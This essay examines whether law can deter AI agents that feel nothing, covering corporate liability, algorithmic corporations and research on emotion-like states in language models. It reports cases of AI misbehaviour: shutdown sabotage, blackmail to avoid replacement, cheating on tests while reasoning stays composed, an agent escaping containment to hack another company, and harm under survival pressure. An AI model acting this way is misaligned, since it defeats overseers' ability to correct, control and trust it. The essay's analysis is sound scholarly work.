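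List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and gather evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures. The conditions do not include feeling, and List has since argued that group agents probably have no conscious experiences. List and Pettit therefore think, as Björnsson and Hess do, that a company can be to blame even if it cannot suffer.

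They also argue that blaming only individuals can leave some responsibility for a disaster unassigned. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the manslaughter case against the company failed because English law then required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was guilty. Parliament later changed the law so that courts could convict a company for gross failures in how its senior managers organised its activities.

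A critic can accept all this and point out that the company understands what drowning means only because its members do. The workers who judged the danger serious could imagine an accident, and without them the procedure would have had no judgments to combine. List and Pettit show that a company need not feel anything beyond what its members feel, but not that an organisation whose members had never felt anything could understand harm.

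The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, writing mainly about AI, takes the opposite view of corporate accountability. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), she argues that the law exists mostly to dissuade people from doing wrong, and that compensation is secondary. Penalties must therefore be able to dissuade anything the law treats as a person. They dissuade humans because we are deeply averse to isolation and to losing power. Treating companies as persons works, she writes, only to the extent that "real humans who have real control" over them suffer when the companies do wrong.

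Her evidence is the shell company, which does little or no business of its own and can let its owners keep their assets out of reach. She describes people who launder money by putting up buildings through such companies, intending the projects to go bankrupt. When the shell loses everything, the people behind it lose nothing they care about.

A shell company creates the deterrence trap by design, because its owner chooses its worth, *W*. If the shell is worth less than the gain from the offence, the probability of detection needed to deter it, *G*/*W*, is greater than 1, so a fine on the shell would not deter the offence even if detection were certain. Finding the owner can be difficult too. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half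 of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in more than a fifth they asked for none.

List and Pettit have a good answer to this example. A shell company is a legal person, but it isn't a group agent because it has no procedures for gathering evidence or forming judgements. Its failure therefore doesn't show that companies with such procedures can't be held accountable. The shell's owner can suffer as much as anyone, but accountability fails because the court cannot find him or cannot take his money.

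Coffee's middle managers are stronger evidence for Bryson than shell companies are. They work for real organisations with boards, rules and plenty to lose, yet penalties on those organisations failed when they did not reach the people making the decisions. Fisse and Braithwaite's findings also favour her, since the executives they studied seem to have minded disgrace even when profits recovered. If penalties on a company worked regardless of what its managers felt, we would expect financial losses to matter more and prestige to matter less.

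The *Herald* disaster supports List and Pettit's view. No individual bore enough of the blame to account for what the company did, and imprisoning a crew member would not have changed how it ran its ships. The evidence on inspections is also somewhat easier to explain on their view, because inspectors can get a company to change its procedures without hurting anyone. Incapacitation is weaker evidence for their view, because the limit on Wells Fargo's growth would have worked whether or not the bank was an agent.

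Neither side can settle the matter with the existing studies, because every company in them employed people who could lose a job or a reputation. Even when shareholders bear a fine, a manager may respond to it because he fears what they will do to him, or simply because company policy is to avoid fines and he follows it, as most of his colleagues usually do. Only a company whose decision-makers did not mind what happened to them, such as one run entirely by software, would let us distinguish between these explanations.

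The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because List and Pettit mainly ask whom we can rightly blame, while Bryson asks what will stop the wrongdoing. A ferry company might deserve blame in its own right and still ignore a fine until the fine threatened somebody's bonus. This is a reason to follow Coffee and pursue both the company and its managers. Penalizing the company gives its board a reason to lower an impossible profit target, and threatening managers with prosecution gives them a reason not to falsify the figures while that target is in place.

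## Can the law deter an artificial agent that feels nothing?

A company run entirely by software would test whether a penalty can work when nobody minds it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) design such a company. They expect it to obey the law because it would need money to pursue its goals. Opponents of legal personhood for AI think fining it would be pointless because nothing in it would mind the fine.

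### Penalties that nothing minds

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making autonomous robots liable for damage they caused, and the Commission soon rejected the idea. One of the opponents' main arguments came from S. M. Solaiman's article *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*, and Bryson had summarised and extended that argument in a 2016 blog post.

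Solaiman thinks a legal person must be able to know and claim its rights, and must also care about the sanctions a court can impose on it. Chimpanzees don't qualify because they cannot argue for their rights, although they can suffer. Companies qualify because people speak for them and suffer when the company loses. Bryson accepts that software could know and assert its rights, so for her its legal personhood depends on whether it can care about sanctions. Solaiman concluded that AI cannot suffer yet, but Bryson argues that the idea of a well-designed AI that suffers makes no sense.

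Bryson argues that prison deters people because, like other social animals, they are averse to isolation. Even a guppy can die of stress when it is alone. A programmer can easily make a robot say "Don't put me in jail!" but cannot easily give it a human's aversion to isolation.

Bryson imagines a robot containing a bomb and a timer that starts whenever the robot is alone. After five minutes, the bomb goes off. Solitude would damage this robot far more than it damages a person, but it would not necessarily motivate the robot. Bryson asks whether the GPS navigator, the alarm clock or the address book in a smartphone would care if somebody installed the same device in the phone.

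The example depends on modular design: engineers like to build systems from separate parts so that they can test, replace or remove one without disturbing the rest. Bryson and her students have built systems with variables that represent emotions, and she is willing to call a robot excited or depressed when such a variable increases or inhibits its actions. But an engineer could isolate or remove the variable, while suffering, as she understands it, cannot be separated from the sufferer in this way.

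But a phone is a poor test of the argument because it does not plan. If the robot's job is to deliver parcels and it can predict what the bomb will do, it has a reason never to be alone for five minutes, because it could deliver nothing after an explosion. The threat would change what the robot did even though it would not feel lonely.

Bryson's description of AI is also out of date. She wrote in 2018 that no AI minded being turned off. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model may have felt nothing, but it acted to prevent the shutdown. Large language models also lack the separate modules of a phone, since training shapes a single network that produces nearly everything they do. Bryson can answer that such systems are badly designed and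 should not be sold. That may be good advice for engineers, but courts will still have to deal with the systems engineers build.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) write in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that the law needs "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". Human officials respond to penalties partly because they can suffer. They value their limited time, their rank and the security that a salary gives their families. But Schmitz and Bryson add that a bureaucracy needs this responsiveness more than it needs its officials to be moral patients. If so, suffering matters because it makes officials responsive, and something else that did so as dependably could replace it. A guarantee is a high standard even for humans, since making an already long prison sentence longer hardly deters offenders.

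Predicting a penalty may not be enough to deter an artificial agent. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the check that reveals the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. The agent may foresee just as clearly that the change will hide the fault, but still make the change because it has no "personal future to protect". Engineers may later retrain it or restrict its tools, but DeBardeleben regards this as engineering feedback, not as a consequence the agent had reason to avoid when it acted.

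### Leverage without fear

Arbel and colleagues think that punishing the people who design, sell and use AI agents would not be enough. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee commits murder and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company might screen its staff more carefully, but it can't read their minds or watch them all day, whereas the employee can simply choose not to kill. They expect the owners of AI agents to be in Wal-Mart's position, because people use agents to avoid checking every decision. Some owners will also be dead, abroad or too poor to pay.

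Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on the agents as well, and they think it can do so without frightening them. They define an agent as anything that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about some state of affairs. Whether an agent is running a vending machine or looking for new drugs, it needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on. They call this the resource constraint thesis. If a court can take an agent's resources, it can influence what the agent does. The agent only has to recognise that it will achieve less with less money, and choose accordingly. It does not have to fear the loss or even want anything in the ordinary sense.

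At present an AI agent owns nothing that a court could take. A proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, and every official act of the A-corp would carry a certificate made with that key. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars or reading a network's settings without changing them. Anything an agent did under its permission would count as the A-corp's act.

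The key is meant to ensure that a penalty reaches the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom is blamed for whatever either does. If the other twin does not care about her sister, she can do as she likes. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, one can confess to everything while the other carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. AI agents create the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because one agent can start a dozen copies of itself for a job and delete them an hour later, and it is hard to tell whether the copies share a goal.

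With an A-corp, a court would not need to know. All the agents would draw on the same money, so a manager would have good reason to be careful about whom it trusted. An agent told to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control of the account to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, though it might let the copy compare taxi fares. Managers would make mistakes, but A-corps that made too many would run out of money for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect those that survived to behave like single agents with stable goals.

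The evidence that AI agents respond to legal penalties is still limited. Arbel and colleagues have put an interactive simulation online to show how language models change their decisions when the expected penalties change. The simulation can show that models act on incentives described to them, but not how an agent would behave months into a job, with its own funds at stake and a good chance of hiding what it had done.

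An A-corp's money also ultimately belongs to its human owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that if the AI's goals diverged from the owner's, the owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner could instead pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. Without a salary, a fine would influence the AI only to the extent that its goal was to run the owner's business well.

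Solaiman's argument may leave room for A-corps. According to Bryson, Solaiman thinks companies can suffer either through the people in them or because losing assets is equivalent to human suffering. Bryson finds the second claim less convincing but admits it has plenty of legal precedent. If the law accepts that claim for an ordinary company, an A-corp that loses its assets would seem to suffer in the same sense.

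Bryson worries more that companies would use artificial legal persons to limit their own liability. A carmaker could make each driverless car legally responsible for its own accidents, which she writes would give Europe "bazillions of new shell companies on wheels". In 2026 she had not changed her mind. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she argues that anything a company can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it held responsibility.

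Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. They argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody, and that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. Courts could still pursue owners who left an A-corp with too little money or used it for fraud. This answers part of Bryson's objection, but it relies on holding liable a human being who can suffer.

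Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes some harm years after its owner's death. They think asking whether the AI is conscious would be a waste of time. They treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, so it can choose to give an AI "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that the AI can be sanctioned but cannot vote.

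Maritime law offers a precedent. When a ship causes damage and its owner is far away or hidden behind other companies, a court can arrest the ship itself, hear a case against it and sell it to pay the victims. Courts adopted this practice because it was useful, and nobody had to believe that ships were conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

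The precedent shows how victims could get their money, but it is less helpful on deterrence. Arresting a ship pressures an owner who wants it back and has no effect on the ship's own conduct. An AI without an owner would itself have to respond to the threat of arrest, and the only reason to expect this is the one Arbel and colleagues give, that it needs resources to achieve its goals.

### One offence under different conditions

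Suppose an A-corp runs a food warehouse and holds 100,000 dollars. It could gain 20,000 dollars by putting new labels on expired stock. The authorities catch 40 percent of such offenders and fine them 60,000 dollars. The expected loss is

0.4 × 60,000 = 24,000 dollars,

which is 4,000 more than the gain. If the AI manager uses money to improve the warehouse, knows the odds and finds each dollar about as useful as the next, it will leave the labels alone. It doesn't have to dread anything.

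Now suppose the A-corp holds only 40,000 dollars, and will have spent the 20,000 by the time a court rules. The court can't collect more than 40,000, so the expected loss falls to 16,000 dollars and the offence is profitable. This is Coffee's deterrence trap, and it doesn't depend on the A-corp's lack of feeling. At this rate of detection, the A-corp needs at least 50,000 dollars within the court's reach before any fine can deter it.

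Legislators could require an AI agent to hold registered capital or insurance, as Leibo and colleagues propose. Their model is the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner was liable for the slave's debts only up to the fund's value. Insurance would make sure that victims got paid, but it would deter the agent only if an offence raised its premiums or ended its cover.

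An A-corp with 40,000 dollars might still have more than that to lose, because a fine that put it out of business would also take away its future earnings. If those earnings are worth more than 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is again above 20,000 dollars and the threat works. A poor A-corp with good prospects is therefore easier to deter than one that is about to close.

Some assets may also be beyond the court's reach. Suppose the A-corp has its original 100,000 dollars but can move 70,000 of it somewhere the court can't seize it. The expected loss is then 40 percent of the remaining 30,000, or 12,000 dollars. The A-corp could also protect the money by giving it to a copy of its manager that runs a second A-corp abroad. If the manager's only concern is that somebody achieves its goal, the money is just as useful to it when the copy holds it.

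Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. Human beings find this hard to do because they have one body and relationships they cannot easily replace. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, so that a new agent inherits its creator's reputation. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to register as A-corps before doing significant business, and to require firms that deal with them to check their credentials. An unregistered copy would then have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue.

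These measures might work, but governments have tried similar ones with companies, and many firms that set up shell companies still fail to ask their clients for proper identification. An agent with copies in several countries would need to find only one careless registrar. Arbel and colleagues call identity-switching an important objection to their proposal, but they do not return to it in their closing replies to critics.

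A fine can also come too late to deter. Suppose the A-corp has the full 100,000 dollars within the court's reach, but its manager's only task is to sell the stock by Friday, and a court might not impose the fine for another two years. The A-corp's expected loss is still 24,000 dollars, but that loss won't affect the task, so it gives the manager no reason to obey the law. A human manager with the same deadline would have to worry about the fine, because she would still need money after Friday. DeBardeleben notes that most AI systems now in use have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that a language model often keeps no memory from one call to the next unless developers add it.

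Arbel and colleagues would answer that an A-corp outlives the agents in it. A senior manager with long-term goals would have a reason to supervise the agent with the Friday deadline, and A-corps without such managers would eventually fail. This is a fair answer for frequent offences, but it doesn't help with a single catastrophic act, because the culprit would go bankrupt only after the damage was done. Arbel and colleagues mention catastrophic "one-shot harms" as another objection but don't reply to it separately.

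The hardest case is an agent whose goal requires no money of its own. DeBardeleben describes something like it. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from a test of hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while still looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No human had directed each step, although OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits and had relied on containment that failed. A fine of 60,000 dollars, or even 60 million, would not have affected the agent's score.

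The agent needed computing power, as the resource constraint thesis predicts, but it did not need to own any because OpenAI was running the test. An agent that can break into other people's systems might also be able to steal computing power instead of buying it. Confiscation gives a court leverage only over agents that depend on property the court can take.

Fines can fail to deter even when the agent's goal does require money. Imagine the manager has 100,000 dollars, needs 120,000 by the end of the year to complete its task, and has no honest way to make the difference. If it obeys the law, it will fail, and if it relabels the food, it has a 60 percent chance of success. A larger fine would not deter it, because it gains nothing by keeping the 100,000 dollars if it fails. Rulers who expect prison after any defeat keep fighting for a similar reason.

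Human offenders can escape fines in all of these ways too. Some have no money, some hide it, some are dying, and some care more about a cause than about anything a court could take. But courts can usually also threaten people with prison and disgrace, which interfere with almost anything a person might be trying to do. This is the strongest part of Bryson's argument. Because people can suffer, the same few penalties work on most of them, whatever their goals. To deter an agent without feelings, a court has to control something the agent needs for its particular goal.

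When a court does control it, the agent holds back without suffering. The claim that deterrence requires "suffering a loss" is then false, unless the phrase means only ending up with fewer resources.

### When victims want the machine to suffer

Punishment is meant partly to deter offenders, but many people also want it to give wrongdoers what they deserve. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that AI would create a "retribution gap". He reasoned that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, but a machine can't deserve it, and sometimes no human will be guilty enough to deserve it either.

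In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) report two replies to Danaher. One is that people can learn to control their desire for retribution, and the other is that the gap is dangerous only if it destabilises moral and legal institutions. Lima and colleagues wanted to know whether people desire retribution at all when the offender is a machine.

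Researchers recruited 3,315 people in the United States online and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, working either independently or under supervision. On a four-point scale starting at 0, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans).

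Those who read about a machine also answered questions on a five-point scale centred on zero. They tended to deny that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), but they leaned towards thinking it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). Although they wanted to punish AI, they were most opposed to letting machines own assets (−0.96), the condition that would make it possible to fine an A-corp.

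Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared machines with both people and companies. They analysed answers from 513 participants, each of whom read about "Jarvis", who was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence. Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, knowingly in some versions and unknowingly in others. In some versions a dry season makes many people ill, and in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

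Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it, but their judgments depended on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They blamed the company about as much as the human employee, which suggests that they did not think an agent had to be a single conscious being to deserve blame. They generally blamed the robot somewhat less. They also seemed to mean it literally when they said that the robot "knew" about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer let them say instead that it merely "had information", and they were no more likely to prefer this wording for the robot than for the human.

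Strangely, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. People might also want someone whose punishment would set an example to others, which unplugging a robot would not do. Either explanation would fit Danaher's argument. But the difference was small, and statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, so the result needs confirmation.

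Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their participants answered before ChatGPT existed. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people may have been imagining futuristic, humanlike machines. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and their views could have changed in either direction.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a short review of later work, found that researchers still knew very little about how the public wants the law to punish AI. Nobody had established whether people would see deleting an AI, reassigning it or taking its virtual assets as punishment. Deletion might not satisfy them, because people do not generally think switching a machine off harms it. Researchers also did not know whether blaming an AI makes people blame its developers less, whether people feel differently about a robot than about a program without a body,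 or how a humanlike design affects their wish to punish.

People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Ungless and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a computer program cheated participants out of their share of a sum of money. Some participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

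Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the courts' response to harm by AI leaves victims feeling that nobody has righted the wrong. Punishing the developer instead of the AI may not close this gap. They quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

The people who ate the relabelled food could get compensation from the A-corp, and the threat of paying it might stop the A-corp from selling expired food again. No court could make the A-corp suffer for what it had done, even if the victims wanted that. But nobody yet knows how many victims would still want that after receiving the money and an honest account of what happened.

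## Should machines be built to fear, to need or to suffer?

People are easier to deter than agents without feelings, so engineers could try to build machines that mind what happens to them. A few neuroscientists think engineers should, mainly because they believe a vulnerable machine might care about others, which a machine with nothing to lose cannot do.

### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin with homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living body within conditions it can survive. When a person's blood sugar falls, she feels hungry and looks for food. Man and Damasio think feelings express the state of the body and help to regulate behaviour. A chess program has no such states. It pursues a goal someone else chose and is no worse off if it loses. Man and Damasio propose giving machines the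 goal of preserving themselves, so that the machines have their own reason to prefer one action to another.

Such a machine would first need a body that can get hurt. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a paper cut wouldn't harm a metal robot, but a robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened its insides. A neural network would learn how outside events affect the machine's internal condition, and the machine would act to prevent or repair damage. Man and Damasio expect the machine to invent ways of protecting itself that no programmer had foreseen.

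That ability is alarming in a powerful machine, and Man and Damasio suggest two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy", to make it safe. The second requires that the machine's feelings always be linked to other people's, so that it cannot feel good while they are in pain.

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and several colleagues applied this idea to AI safety. They complained that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond in a suitable tone, as sociopaths learn to do. They argued that only a machine that was itself vulnerable and shared other people's distress could be trusted not to harm them. The comparison with sociopaths supports this argument less than it seems to, because the evidence that psychopaths have a broad moral deficit is weak.

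Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio has since received an American patent for a version that could run entirely in software. A program would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would stabilise it. This resembles a conscience more than a criminal law, because the penalty follows from the act itself. Nobody has to catch the offender, so a ring like Gyges's would not help. But designers would still have to decide which actions upset the balance. An agent trying to keep its variables in balance might also learn to adjust them without behaving any better, much as people drink to stop feeling guilty.

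Crable also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid detection. So people who want vulnerable machines do not necessarily want machines that fear punishment.

### What the simulations showed

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports the best-known test of the idea, a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping at every step, and only food restores it.

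Each agent has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from its ideal state, and it learns to keep that number down. With Yoshida and Man's settings, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Let *D*₁ be the agent's own drive, *D*₂ its partner's, and *w* the weight that the partner's drive has for the agent. The agent tries to reduce

*D* = *D*₁ + *wD*₂.

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the agent passes the food, its own energy may drop, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. The agent eats when *w* is zero, because it gains nothing by passing the food. When *w* is 0.5, its partner's recovery lowers *D* by 0.5 × 2.94, or about 1.47, so passing the food is better.

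The trained agents behaved as this calculation predicts. Those that could see their partner's energy level, but whose own drive did not depend on it, hardly ever helped. Those whose drives were coupled to their partner's kept themselves and their partner alive. They passed food mostly when it was needed if they could see what the partner needed, and too often if they could not. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, included agents that moved around a field. One of them collected food and took it to a partner that had become too weak to move.

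The agents that Yoshida and Man describe as vulnerable help because the partner's need counts in the formula. It would count even if the agents had no needs of their own, so vulnerability does not explain the helping. An agent's own need, the term *D*₁, gives it a reason to keep the food, and without that term it would feed its partner every time. The simulation supports giving an agent a stake in somebody else's welfare, which a designer could also do for an agent that needed nothing.

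A defender of vulnerable machines can reply that an agent learns what others need from its own needs. In a further experiment, the agents could see only an outward "expression" of each other's energy. The agent with the food learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then used this to interpret its partner's. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing themselves. A machine and a human being would not share one, and the machine might learn more about people by studying people.

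Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result in a program small enough to inspect step by step. An agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. It did so only when the partner's distress disturbed its own internal balance. When Sanyal cut this connection, or sent a false signal through it, the helping stopped. Sharing the partner's distress was not always enough, because the helping also stopped when Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, however strongly the two agents were coupled. The agent may then have been too needy to help, or may have had too little time for a rescue.

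Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They think a machine could develop care without anyone building in a connection to other people's distress. A machine that can die will try to keep as many options open as it can, because each option is another way to survive. Other agents can add to its options by cooperating or reduce them by getting in the way, so over a long enough period it has a reason to keep them safe and capable. Such a machine should also be wary of anything irreversible, and Christov-Moore and colleagues regard this caution as a safeguard against drastic decisions.

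The first part of this argument has the same limit as Gauthier's account of cooperation. A machine that could secure its own survival would have much less reason to look after anyone else. The second part could make matters worse, since the most irreversible event for a mortal machine is its own destruction. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine with a drive to survive might resist being shut down or corrected, but reply that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world may be more dangerous if it has no stake in it. That is possible, but we can't establish it by simulating agents that pass food to each other.

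### Desperation in a language model

Nobody designed today's language models to have bodily needs, but models trained on human writing have internal states that work somewhat like emotions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

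The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity inside its network. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions, leaving a pattern characteristic of, say, desperation. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They call what remains an emotion vector.

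To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers gave the model messages that differed only in a number. In one example, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The researchers also steered the model, which means adding a vector to the network's activity or subtracting it while the model runs. When they strengthened "blissful" while the model read about a possible activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity. Strengthening "hostile" made it less likely to.

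In a test of blackmail, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and that steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to zero.

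Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds that the model tested was an early version and that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail. It also describes programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheat had passed the tests. The model cheated more often when this vector was strengthened and less often when the "calm" vector was strengthened.

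When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more, often with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased by just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so someone supervising it by reading that reasoning could have missed the problem.

Something that works like desperation therefore made this model's conduct worse. But desperation differs from fear of a fair penalty, which threatens only those who do wrong. Alex faced replacement even if it behaved perfectly, and blackmail was its way to prevent that. It was in much the same position as the leaders who fight on because they expect prison or death after any defeat. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether a model that could stay safe by behaving well would behave better if it were more afraid.

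Another of Anthropic's results slightly supports the view that fear restrains. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and Anthropic suggests that the model had lost its hesitation. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but at high levels of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether negative emotions in general make a model behave better or worse, since nervousness could keep a model from committing blackmail and desperation could lead it to try.

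Attempts to reproduce the blackmail result in other models have found weaker effects. *Gemotions*, a replication with one of Google's Gemma models, reports blackmail in 86 percent of trials without steering, 89 percent with added desperation and 82 percent with added calm. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and a rate that starts at 86 percent cannot rise much. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that a "desperate versus calm" signal could also make blackmail more or less frequent in a smaller Gemma model.

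*MemeEconomy* (2026) also put models under pressure, but without altering their internal activity. Ten language models chose between memes, some of them harmful, in a simulated economy. When their survival depended on their earnings, all ten chose the harmful meme more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. They still mostly understood the event and the audience, but the most advanced models mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning. Threatening an agent's survival can therefore make it more willing to cause harm and less open about it.

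Guilt may work better than need. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports that five of eleven models changed their ethical behaviour significantly when resources were scarce. The researchers then gave two of the most antisocial models simulated hormones. After harming someone, a model received a message that its "cortisol" was high and that it felt strong guilt. After helping someone, it received a correspondingly pleasant message. Unethical behaviour fell in both models.

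This experiment is close to a direct test of whether something like guilt can restrain an artificial agent, and it apparently can. But the message followed the offence automatically, with a certainty no police force can match. It also worked as text, without the models having to suffer, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a real capacity for suffering would have restrained them more.

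### Whether anything is felt

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotions lead it to behave in ways modelled on an emotional human being. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that recorded the assistant's own mood. The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and when the model writes a story they track the characters' feelings. An active "desperate" vector is therefore not enough to show that the assistant is desperate, let alone that it minds being desperate.

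The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these are emotions even in the functional sense. They don't require a body or conscious feeling. They think a group of people can be collectively afraid if its attention narrows, it decides faster and the change lasts as long as the threat does. They see nothing comparable in Claude, because an emotion vector influences the next word in the same way as anything else in the text and does not reorganise how the model processes information. The pattern in the programming tasks, which built up over repeated failures and faded after success, looks a little more like an emotional episode than they allow. But their criticism is mostly about what to call these states, and a state that can more than triple the rate of blackmail matters to anyone the model might blackmail, whatever it is called.

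The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a program that represents desperation does not feel desperate, just as a simulated flood is not wet, and making the program more intelligent would not change this. But Seth notes that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks conscious machines already exist, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested they may be possible fairly soon.

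If Seth is right that feeling depends on a living body that has to keep itself going, language models probably feel nothing. A soft robot that had to maintain itself would imitate at least some of what he thinks matters, though it might still not be alive in the relevant sense. This is awkward for the proposal to build vulnerable machines, because the closer engineers came to making a machine that minded what happened to it, the more reason they would have to worry about what they were doing to it.

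### The wrong of making something that can suffer

If others can control a being by making it suffer, they can also wrong it. This is true of people too, but people already exist, and a legal system has to deal with them as they are. Parents create children who can suffer, but normally not so that they can threaten them with suffering. A company that made a machine able to suffer so that courts could punish it would be creating a victim in order to control it. If a court then convicted the wrong machine, or ten thousand identical copies of it, the suffering would be real, and the company could have avoided it by building machines that can't suffer.

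In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that engineers could cause suffering without noticing, because there is no accepted theory of what makes a system suffer. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale. The systems that suffer might have no legal protection and no way to convince anyone of it. The people who made this suffering possible would be responsible for all of it, since it would not otherwise exist.

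Metzinger thinks that suffering requires more than consciousness. The system must also have a model of itself, be in states it wants to escape, and be unable to see those states as anything other than its own condition. Designers of vulnerable machines deliberately provide something like the first two, a self to protect and internal states to escape. On his account, they are creating some of the conditions for suffering without knowing whether the rest will follow.

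It is hard to decide what the moratorium should cover. If Hinton is right, it should already apply to ordinary language models, while on Seth's view it would hardly affect them. Metzinger can answer that this uncertainty is why he wants researchers to wait. But he is asking companies to give up something they find valuable because of a risk that nobody can measure, and they have easily ignored such requests before.

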